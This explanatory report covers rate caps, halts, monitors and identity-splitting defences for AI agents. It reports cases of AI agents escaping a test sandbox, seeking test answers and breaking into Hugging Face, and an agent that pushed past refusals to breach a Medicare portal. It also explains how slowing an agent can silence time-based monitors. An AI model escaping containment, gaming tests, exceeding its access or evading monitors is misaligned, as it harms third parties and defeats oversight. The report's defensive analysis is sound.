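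Existing exchange rules did little to help. When Wang and Saxena added a simplified version of the US price bands, the headline triggered no trading pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the band moved down with the price, as it does in any slow fall.

### AllPath

The trading agent AllPath has had hard limits outside the model since it began running in August 2026. Zhang (2026) reports on seven and a half weeks of its operation in *AllPath*. The agent trades at live market prices through a practice account, without real money.

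Ordinary software, without a language model, checks the agent's trading rules against prices every 15 to 60 minutes. It also caps the value of each order and the number of trades a day. The value cap doesn't apply to orders that close an option position, because closing one reduces risk. At night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the trading rules. During the review, it can use its tools at most 12 times, and it can't place orders, change how much authority a strategy has, or turn off a strategy's monitoring.

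From 11 to 27 August, the operator, Zhang, had to approve every change from the nightly review. Then, until 2 October, the software applied these changes automatically, usually within two minutes. If the account fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, a loss trigger would restore the approval requirement until a person reset the trigger. Trading would continue in the meantime, making this a milder response than a halt.

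The trigger never fired, so the trial shows nothing about whether it would have acted in time.

The agent and its chat assistant proposed 119 changes in all:

| Source of the proposal | Proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, with human approval | 6 | 4 approved, 2 vetoed |
| Nightly review, automatic | 56 | All applied |
| Chat with the operator, with human approval | 57 | 53 approved, 1 vetoed, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

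The operator issued all three vetoes, and the software's checks rejected none of the changes. In both vetoes of the nightly review, the agent had proposed buying after prices had risen. Its proposals were consistent and within every limit, but the operator thought the rise in semiconductor shares was part of a cycle and preferred to wait, a disagreement that could not have been written as a cap on order size.

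Human approval took a median of 8.8 hours. Removing the approval requirement in effect postponed human review. The agent added 19 rules on its own authority, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. The delay cost no real money because this was a practice account.

Several of AllPath's limits did not work. One strategy capped its positions at "12", meaning 12%, but the software measured positions as fractions, so 20% was 0.2 and no position ever reached the cap. The nightly review found this error. Four other strategies were left in draft form for days with their stop-losses switched off, while the screens showed them as normal. The operator found that problem by hand. Zhang is cautious about the trial, which had one operator, who also wrote it up, and which compared the two approval policies in different weeks of a changing market.

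### Halts and delays for whole populations

The crashes Wang and Saxena describe came from many agents acting at once, and a cap on each agent doesn't account for what the others are doing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes limits for the whole group. Agents would trade services in a market separated from the open internet. Automatic monitors would check for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power.

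The response would come in tiers. The market might first charge the fastest agents more per transaction or limit their request rates, and in a serious case it would pause all non-essential activity. Each halt would trigger an analysis, and full activity would resume only after a person or system had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The length of a halt would therefore depend on the investigation, unlike the fixed 15 minutes of a US market halt. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on every interaction, so that an agent can't send a million requests for free, though they acknowledge that this has drawbacks.

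They set no thresholds and say that such markets still need prototypes and evaluation. The fast path comes closest to testing their idea, because it froze hundreds of simulated agents at once. But it had one trigger and one response, in a market where the harm was simply a wrong price. Nobody has shown that a monitor could recognise less obvious harm among agents doing many kinds of work.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, suggests mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. For example, an energy company could cut its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents might switch to it at once. The company might then raise its price to cope, and the agents would all move to the next one. A delay would give companies, regulators and other agents time to respond. The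 study credits the idea to a 2025 paper by Hadfield and Koh, and cites no trial of it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that slower agents do less damage. In Wang and Saxena's outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents drove the price down 35.9% when they made a decision every minute, 24.6% when they made one every two minutes, and 17.3% when they made one every four minutes. However, the slower agents also made fewer decisions, whereas a delay leaves the number of decisions unchanged.

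A fixed delay also doesn't spread decisions out. If ten thousand agents all wait an hour before switching supplier, they still switch together, but an hour later and using old prices, which could make the swings worse. Varying the timing may work better. When all the simulated trading agents had four-minute decision cycles, the headline crashed the market in every run. When each of 400 agents had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs, but with 600 agents it crashed in 97%.

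Reid and colleagues also propose *clearance periods*, in which either agent's owner can cancel a deal before it becomes final. They give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiations, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. With a clearance period, the company could still cancel. This use of a delay is easier to defend because the owner knows which transaction to look at and can stop it.

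One proposal for resources that many agents share, such as an allowance of computing credits, is to slow agents down automatically at thresholds they can't see. Hiding the thresholds would make it harder for agents to learn to stay just below them, but it would also keep honest users from planning around them.

All of these population-wide measures need someone with the authority to impose them. A marketplace can halt the agents that trade on it, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can halt agents across many platforms at once, and that an operator that tried might have no legal protection against claims from those it interrupted.

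## When slowing a system reduces the damage it does

A rate cap slows harm but doesn't end it. The total damage still depends on how long people take to notice the harm (the detection latency, *d*) and then to stop it (the response time, *h*).

### Three damage formulas

Suppose a fault makes a company's billing program send wrong bills at a rate of *r* an hour. If staff find the fault at a scheduled check, *d* hours after it began, the number of wrong bills is

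damage = *r*(*d* + *h*)

If the program sends 600 wrong bills an hour, is checked after two hours and takes another half hour to stop, customers receive 1,500 wrong bills. A cap of 60 bills an hour reduces that to 150, but correct bills also go out at a tenth of the speed all year. The company could get the same protection at full speed by finding and stopping the fault within 15 minutes.

If there is no scheduled check, the company may find out only from its customers. Say one customer in 100 complains, and staff investigate after five complaints. That takes about 500 wrong bills, whether the program sends them in an hour or a week. When people notice harm only after *n* harmful actions,

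damage = *n* + *rh*

With *n* = 500 and the same half-hour response, the company sends 800 wrong bills at full speed and 530 with the cap. The cap delays discovery from 50 minutes to more than eight hours, and it reduces only the number of wrong bills sent during the response. The reduction is larger when the response is slower. With a three-hour response, the totals are 2,300 at full speed and 680 with the cap.

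Many companies rely on both complaints and scheduled checks, and a cap can work better there than it would with complaints alone. At 600 bills an hour, the complaints arrive before the two-hour check, and the company sends 800 wrong bills. With a cap of 60 an hour, the check comes first, and the company sends 150.

Some harm also feeds on itself. A thief who gets into one email account may find passwords there for several more. If the number of hijacked accounts grows at a rate *g* per hour, one account becomes

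damage = e^(*g*(*d* + *h*))

Suppose the number doubles every half hour, so *g* is about 1.39. After two and a half hours it has doubled five times and the thief has 32 accounts. If a cap makes the thief ten times slower, the number doubles only every five hours, and the average after two and a half hours is 1.4. With ten hours to work in, the thief would have about a million accounts at full speed and four with the cap. (In practice the thief would run out of accounts, just as worms run out of vulnerable machines.)

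The saving is again much smaller if people notice compounding harm only when it reaches a certain size. If the alarm goes off at 500 accounts and the response takes half an hour, the thief ends up with 1,000 accounts at full speed and about 536 with the cap.

### When one action does all the harm

In the billing example, each action does a little harm. But a command that deletes every file does all its damage in one step, and even a strict rate cap lets it through. A delay before the deletion could help if someone reviews the command in time.

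According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how closely software should monitor an agent depends on the stakes, on whether the agent's actions can be undone, and on what its design lets it do. The group counts payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. It warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, which is a reason to focus monitoring on irreversible actions.

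A rate cap can still protect against a single disastrous action if staff notice the program's smaller errors and stop it first. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a faulty program's actions is disastrous, and staff stop it after two and a half hours. At 600 actions an hour, the chance of a disaster before then is about 14%. At 60 an hour, it is 1.5%. If the program makes no other visible errors, the cap only postpones the disaster, from an average of 17 hours to about a week.

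### When a slower system looks normal

Slowing a system can also make its faults harder to notice. In the first formula, a tenfold slowdown stops being useful if it makes *d* + *h* ten times as long, which for the billing program means 25 hours instead of two and a half. Suppose staff had found the fault after two hours only because an alarm for unusually high volume went off. At 60 bills an hour, the alarm would not have gone off. If the next safeguard were an audit a week later, the company would have sent about 10,000 wrong bills instead of 1,500.

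In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) found a version of this problem in monitors for AI agents. Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades over time. The designer sets how many seconds the score takes to fade, so the score depends on how fast the agent works as well as on what it does.

In the simplest monitor Modgil tested, each failed action adds 0.15 to the score, the score halves every 150 seconds, and an alarm goes off at 0.7. If an agent acts 600 times an hour, or once every six seconds, and every action fails, the score reaches 0.71 after the fifth failure, within half a minute. If it acts only 60 times an hour, the score loses almost a quarter of its value between actions and levels off at 0.62, so the alarm never goes off.

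Modgil's main experiment used a more complicated score, meant to represent an agent's "frustration", with the same half-life and threshold. He replayed records of 20 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software bugs, using different gaps between the actions.

| Gap between actions | Runs in which the alarm went off | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second or less | 20 of 20 | 18 |
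| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | None | 0 |

The agent did exactly the same things at every gap length. At gaps of a second or less, once the score crossed the threshold, it stayed there for the rest of the run, so a supervisor couldn't use the alarm to tell when something went wrong. At gaps of a minute or more, the alarm was almost always silent.

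To find out how fast agents work, Modgil timed five debugging runs with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. The median gap was 1.53 seconds and the longest was about 16 seconds, so the monitor would have sounded almost constantly. He first presented this as typical of coding agents, but a corrected version of the paper limits the claim to the setup he measured. In a later comparison, agents using larger models worked more slowly, and their sessions were too short for the score to build up.

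A monitor that counts actions instead of seconds doesn't have this problem. Modgil tested one that adds 0.9 for each failed action and subtracts 0.1 for each successful one, and it gave the same alarms at every speed. But it gave about 26 in a typical run, so they were not necessarily useful. He also tried an alarm that goes off only when the score first rises past the threshold, and resets once the score falls well below it. This fixed the constant alarm, going off at most three times per run, but it was just as silent as the original when the gaps were long.

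This is a small study by one researcher, and the monitors were meant to detect agents that were struggling rather than doing harm, but the arithmetic applies more widely. An engineer who puts a rate cap on an agent should check whether its monitor measures anything in seconds, because the cap could inadvertently disable the monitor.

Counting also has a drawback, because the second damage formula then applies to the agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that intervenes when a coding agent keeps looping or stays in the same state for five steps. In one set of runs, it intervened after the agent had done an average of 32% of its work. That share would be the same at any speed, so a speed cap would reduce only what the agent did between the alarm and the stop. The monitor also didn't separate failing runs from successful ones very well. About 86% of the runs it flagged in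 that set failed, but the failure rate across the whole set was nearly as high.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The billing example assumed that someone notices the harm within two hours. Computer break-ins usually take far longer to discover. In the cases that Mandiant, a Google company, investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In spying cases, and in cases where North Koreans had got jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days.

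A cap that limited an intruder to 150 harmful actions could allow only about 11 actions a day over 14 days, or just over one a day over 122 days. Hardly any useful program could work under such a cap.

These figures describe people who were trying to hide, so they are weak evidence of how soon a company would notice a fault in its own agent. They do show how a lack of monitoring can delay detection. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to intruders who stay on equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often has no monitoring software. Only 52% of the organisations found the first evidence themselves. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the records of how the break-in began were gone by the time anyone looked. A cap that spreads harm over many months could also mean that the records of how it began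 are gone before anyone investigates.

Other attacks leave almost no time to respond. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group, which does the serious damage. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Slowing the handover tenfold would give defenders less than four minutes. That might be enough time for software to respond, but it is very little for a person who has to be woken up first.

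### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out and looked for answers to the test. The dates below come from that account, OpenAI's longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

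| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal server. After another alert, OpenAI took the server offline. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed. |
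| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by a new route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion at some point in this week, and disclosed it on the 16th without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | A further alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |
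| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. |

Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, but OpenAI took eight or nine days from the first break-in to realise that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had its first chance to stop them much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others.

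Hugging Face later reconstructed the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily totals of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130, or 17,613 in all. These figures make it possible to estimate which rate caps would have mattered.

A cap meant to protect a server from overload would probably have made no difference. Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged only 320 actions an hour. The strictest level in Microsoft's toolkit allows five requests a second, so if each action were one request, the agents could have done everything in under an hour without exceeding it.

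A much stricter cap of 60 actions an hour, shared by all the agents, would have limited them to about 6,500 actions in the same four and a half days. They took about 4,900 on 9 and 10 July, before they entered Hugging Face's main systems, so under the cap they would have been in the early stages of the break-in by 13 July. If Hugging Face had still noticed them when it did, the cap would have prevented most of the intrusion.

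But Hugging Face might well have noticed a slower intrusion later, because its detection software combined several signals that the intrusion produced, and those signals would have appeared more slowly. If nobody had stopped the agents before OpenAI's alert on 19 July, they could have taken about 15,000 actions by then, even at 60 an hour. Keeping them out of Hugging Face's main systems until that date would have required a cap of about 20 an hour, or one action every three minutes for the whole group. OpenAI's alert came from the agents' later activity on its own servers, which such a cap would also have delayed.

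All these estimates assume that the agents would have taken the same actions in the same order. A count of actions is also only a rough measure of harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agents were largely mapping out what they could do. The most damaging steps, such as copying private data, may have been a small part of the total.

A quicker response would have done more than any plausible cap. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced it to the agents. OpenAI might have prevented the intrusion by stopping the tests then until it understood what the agents were doing. It did interrupt the tests in early July, but it restarted them after repairing the weaknesses it had found, when the leaders of the response didn't yet know how much the agents had been communicating with one another. The agents found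 another way out the next day.

OpenAI has since shortened its response times. Software now monitors the models' written reasoning during these tests, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the busiest day's average rate, the agents could take about 320 actions in the hour before a pause, less than 2% of the number they took, and a tenfold slowdown would reduce that to about 32.

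OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert.

Hugging Face reduced its own response time by using language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have one ready.

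### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody noticed for weeks. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from documents that the government gave to parliament:

- **The act.** Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent got into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.
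- **The discovery.** OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs.
- **The warning to the government.** On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
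- **The public disclosure.** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the incident on 23 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The two dates probably differ only because of time zones, since it was still 18 June in the United States.

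OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to report it. The agency then took five days to close the portal. For up to 88 days after the break-in, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

No reasonable rate cap would have made a difference here. The agent needed about an hour, so even if it had been slowed tenfold, it would have finished the same afternoon. To still be at work on 12 August, it would have had to run about 1,300 times slower, which is one action every 13 hours if the break-in took 100 actions.

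A halt might have worked if repeated attempts to get past refusals had triggered it. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, and Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Software could pause such an agent and ask a person to review its activity. Legitimate programs also meet refusals often, for instance when a page has moved or a password has expired, so the trigger would need testing for false halts.

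### Choosing a cap to fit the response

Slowing a system gives people time to limit the damage if someone is watching it, the harm shows early and a response is ready. At OpenAI in June, the alert came early, but the staff who saw it didn't stop the test. In the Medicare case, nobody was watching. The Ronin bridge came closer to meeting all three conditions in 2024, when the white-hat hackers raised the alarm themselves and Ronin could pause withdrawals quickly.

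Rearranging the first formula gives the highest safe rate, which is the damage a company can tolerate divided by *d* + *h*, the time it takes to find and stop a fault. A company that can tolerate 100 wrong bills and needs two and a half hours to find and stop a fault should cap its program at 40 bills an hour. If it cut that time to 15 minutes, it could allow 400 an hour.

Companies can measure these times in drills by planting a harmless fault and seeing how long staff take to stop it. The drill should run at the capped speed, in case the slower fault is harder to notice. The average result isn't a safe guide. If one drill in 20 takes ten hours, a cap of 40 bills an hour will occasionally let 400 wrong bills through. Limiting the errors to 100 in those cases would require a cap of 10 an hour. A company that has no idea how long a fault might go unnoticed can't choose a rate this way and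 needs a total cap instead.

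## Splitting activity across identities to stay under a cap

A cap on each account does little to limit someone who can open many accounts. *Identity splitting* means spreading one actor's activity over many accounts or agents so that each stays under its own cap. Computer scientists use the term *Sybil attack* for one actor posing as many actors.

If each identity may take *c* actions, *N* identities may take *Nc*. The cap therefore limits an actor only if an extra identity costs more than the *c* actions it allows are worth. Suppose a website allows each account 100 searches a day, and a firm that is copying the site's data values each search at a penny. An extra account is then worth £1 a day. If it costs £2 to set up, it pays for itself in two days, and the firm has reason to open a thousand. If the site bans such accounts within a day, the cap works, because the firm spends £2 to gain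 £1.

The site could also lower the cap or charge for accounts, but a lower cap restricts honest users every day. Honest users also have to pay a sign-up fee, though only once. A quicker ban hurts only the honest users whom the site bans by mistake.

### Why identities are hard to tell apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two others were separate machines. He was considering systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' machines, where one machine posing as several could lose every copy. Anyone who wants to cap each user's activity has to solve the same problem.

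If no trusted authority vouches for anyone, the computer can set newcomers a task that one machine couldn't do twice at the same time, such as a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. Or it can accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods leave openings:

- A machine with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest user can pass as *ρ* users. If an old laptop can solve the puzzle in time, a server 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 laptops.
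- If newcomers don't all take the test at the same moment, one machine can pass as any number. A single laptop could open 1,440 accounts a day, one a minute.
- If *q* members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who already has *q* identities can add as many more as it likes.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak attacker can gain one extra identity for every *q* honest members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it could pose as a different newcomer to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

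Preventing participants from using multiple identities would require them all to have nearly equal resources and to test every identity at the same time. Douceur argued that no large system could meet those conditions, so large systems need an authority to verify identities.

Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. A website that counts by network address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that unrelated changes, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, could undermine these systems.

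Cryptography doesn't solve the problem by itself. A digital signature can show that the same user has come back, but one person can create a million signing keys.

### Splitting cash deposits

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The threshold doesn't block larger transactions, but people who want to avoid the report split their cash much as they would under a cap.

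The main defence against splitting is to add the pieces back together. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the federal banking regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its US branches and count weekend deposits as Monday's, so if someone deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Sunday, the total for Monday is $12,000.

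FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a 2003 ruling from the Treasury's financial crime bureau, applies the rule to a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to file a report. It would have had to file even if the customer had sent the money to two different people.

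Adding up transactions works only if someone can see them all. If the customer had used two unrelated companies, neither would have known of more than $7,000. Two deposits of $9,000 on different days also stay under the threshold. US law therefore makes it a crime, known as *structuring*, to split transactions to evade reporting. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets out the offence, which dates from 1986 and covers transactions with one or more institutions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another US law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

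Structuring is a crime only if the purpose is to avoid the report. A café that deposits its takings of $9,000 every evening commits no offence. Software that checks only the amounts can't make this distinction. A court can consider purpose, but only after the event and only if the authorities can find the person responsible. Prosecution is therefore a weaker threat to someone who runs anonymous accounts from another country.

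The reporting threshold for banks may soon rise. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). Banks would then file fewer reports on cafés, but people who split deposits to avoid a report could make each deposit larger.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

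The largest reported case of splitting against an AI company involves *distillation*, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account.

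Usage varied widely around the average. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic's cap on requests per minute can't explain why the companies needed so many accounts. At the "Start" tier's 4,000 requests a minute, one account could have sent all 16 million in under three days. The tier's spending cap of $500 a month would have been more of an obstacle, and 24,000 accounts could together spend $12 million a month. The companies also had other reasons to use many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so they couldn't open large accounts in their own names, and Anthropic could easily have spotted and banned a single account sending millions of similar requests.

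The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A harmless-looking request, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Network addresses and request metadata then pointed to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

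All of this is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases, but it doesn't name those companies or publish the records behind its figures. It also doesn't say how long each campaign ran before detection or how often its detectors flag honest customers. Anthropic had a political interest in the story too, because it cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

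### Why agents make splitting cheaper

A person would need helpers to run a hundred accounts by hand, but copies of an AI agent can run them without any. The copies can work from the same instructions and tell each other which accounts still have some allowance left. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion showed that large groups of agents can exchange messages. Splitting the work also adds little to the computing bill, because a hundred agents that each do ten tasks use roughly as much computing as one agent that does a thousand.

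Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, shows how many agents people create when nothing stops them. The security company Wiz got into its database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site did not limit the rate of registration. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

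If Moltbook had allowed each agent one post an hour, the average owner could have posted 88 times an hour, though nothing suggests that most of these owners were trying to get round a limit. Some people may have had several owner accounts, so the number of people could be lower than 17,000.

The database also exposed the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents. A token is in effect an agent's proof of identity, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, so a thief could have acted through other people's agents. A cap on each owner would then have counted the thief's activity toward the victims' limits.

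Bans also have less effect on agents than on people. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for how groups of agents could maintain a shared store of knowledge, Johnson (2026) notes that banning an agent's identity has few social consequences for it. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, so they may not know they have been punished. Johnson concludes that software has to enforce every penalty, because an agent may not learn from being punished.

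Detection could also become harder. Anthropic relied partly on similar behavior across accounts, but honest customers who use the same agent software also send similar requests. This similarity becomes weaker evidence as more people rely on a few popular agents.

### Caps for each owner

One remedy is to apply the cap to the combined activity of all an owner's agents, as US banks add up a customer's cash transactions. Moltbook's owners could then have made at most 17,000 posts an hour between them, instead of 1.5 million.

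This requires someone to establish who owns what. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by a trusted authority is the most commonly cited defence, and the only one that could eliminate Sybil attacks. But Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Even an honest check doesn't stop people from renting out their certificates, and an extra identity then costs whatever they charge.

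Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a registration system for agents that could support such caps. It works as follows.

1. A user proves to an outside identity service that they are human and opens an account with a central registry, the Provider.
2. The user registers each agent. The Provider links it to its owner and to the device it runs on.
3. An agent that wants to contact another asks the Provider for a one-time key. The receiving agent's owner decides who may have keys, and how many each agent may get.
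4. The receiving agent accepts the key and issues a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. The agent that asked for it needs a new key to get another.

Suppose an owner allows each outside agent ten keys, and each key yields a token for 50 requests. One agent can then make 500 requests, but someone with 20 agents can make 10,000. Registration gives the Provider the records it would need to count those 20 agents together and apply one cap to that person, but it doesn't prevent the splitting by itself.

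In tests where agents scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote documents together, SAGA added little delay and didn't make them worse at their tasks. Syros and colleagues assume that the outside service verifies people reliably, so the tests don't show that SAGA would stop a Sybil attack. Users also give up some privacy, because the Provider can see which agents contact each other.

An owner's total includes only activity by registered agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can count its own agents, and a marketplace can require registration for entry. On the open internet, an owner who reaches the cap in one marketplace can continue in another, like the customer with two unrelated banks.

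### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

A service can also charge for each identity without knowing who is behind it. Some blockchains do this incidentally. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that a common type of programmable account on Ethereum costs about 18 times as much to create as an ordinary transfer. If a transfer costs five cents, a new account costs about 90 cents, which discourages someone who wants a few searches but not someone who can steal $1,000 with each account.

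A fee costs every user the same, but a deposit can cost abusers more because the service returns it to users who behave. Suppose each account needs a $100 deposit. At 5% interest, an honest user gives up $5 a year. An abuser with a one-in-five chance of losing the deposit that year expects to lose another $20. If the service never catches anyone, abusers lose only the same $5 as honest users. Blockchains already use such deposits, called stakes, to discourage misconduct.

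Johnson's proposal restricts new agents until they have built up a record. Until then, an agent has the minimum voting weight, can't review others' work, and has its own contributions checked more closely. This is a small burden for honest agents, but also for a patient attacker, who can start a thousand agents today and use them in three months. Johnson simulated the proposal with 100 agents but left a full analysis of attacks to later work.

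Splitting activity across accounts doesn't reduce a charge on each action. A thousand actions at a cent each cost $10 whether they come from one account or a thousand. The tiny tax on interactions that Tomašev and colleagues suggest works this way, though it has to be high enough to matter to an abuser and low enough for everyone else to afford.

### Caps on the target

The simplest way to make splitting useless is to cap what the target accepts from everyone combined. If a database answers at most 100 requests a second, an attacker with a million accounts can't get more than 100 answers a second from it. The Ronin bridge's daily cap and the shared bucket in Microsoft's toolkit both work this way.

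But one actor can then use up the allowance and leave nothing for anyone else. Suppose 50 honest users each send the database one request a second and an attacker sends 950. The database can answer only a tenth of the total. How many answers the honest users get depends on how it chooses:

| How the database shares 100 answers a second | Honest users' answers if the attacker has 1 account | If the attacker has 950 accounts |
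|---|---|---|
| At random among requests | 5 | 5 |
| Equally among accounts, passing on unused shares | 50 | 5 |
| Equally among verified owners, passing on unused shares | 50 | 50 |

The total stays within its limit in every case. Giving each account an equal share fully protects honest users from an attacker with one account, but not from one who splits activity across several. To treat people fairly as well, a service still needs to know who they are.

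A person can crowd out the others without doing anything wrong. The white hats' first withdrawal from the Ronin bridge used up most of that day's ether allowance, and a rich customer could have done the same.

A cap on each target also fails when the harm is spread over many targets. A fraudster who sends one message to each of a million people stays under any sensible limit on what one person may receive. But in Anthropic's case the target was its whole service, and a cap on all use of Claude low enough to stop the distillation would presumably have turned away most of its paying customers.

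### A rule that splitting can't beat

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a version of this problem when they share out a loss. Traders there borrow heavily to bet on prices. If a sudden price move wipes out some traders and nobody will take over their bets, the exchange closes some of the winning traders' bets, which is called *auto-deleveraging*. A winner who wants to stay in the market has a reason to hide part of the bet in another account.

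*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines when a rule defeats such splitting. A trader with a bet of size *q* and equity (their own money) of *E* may divide both among any number of accounts, as long as the totals stay the same. A rule is *Sybil resistant* if no such split reduces the total amount that the exchange closes across the trader's accounts.

Most exchanges queue accounts by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of the bet divided by the equity), and close the first account's bet completely before they touch the second. Campbell and colleagues show that this isn't Sybil resistant, and propose a rule that is. Under their rule, the exchange lowers the highest leverage first, until it has closed as much as it needs to and every account is at or below a common level *t*.

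Suppose Ann and Bob each have a $100,000 bet and the same percentage profit. Ann has $20,000 of equity, so her leverage is 5. Bob has $30,000, so his is about 3.3. The exchange has to close $100,000 of bets. Ann can keep one account or split it into two with $10,000 of equity each, one with a $90,000 bet and the other with a $10,000 bet.

| Rule | Closed for Ann with one account | Closed for Ann with two accounts |
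|---|---|---|
| Queue | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Common level | $60,000 | $67,500 |

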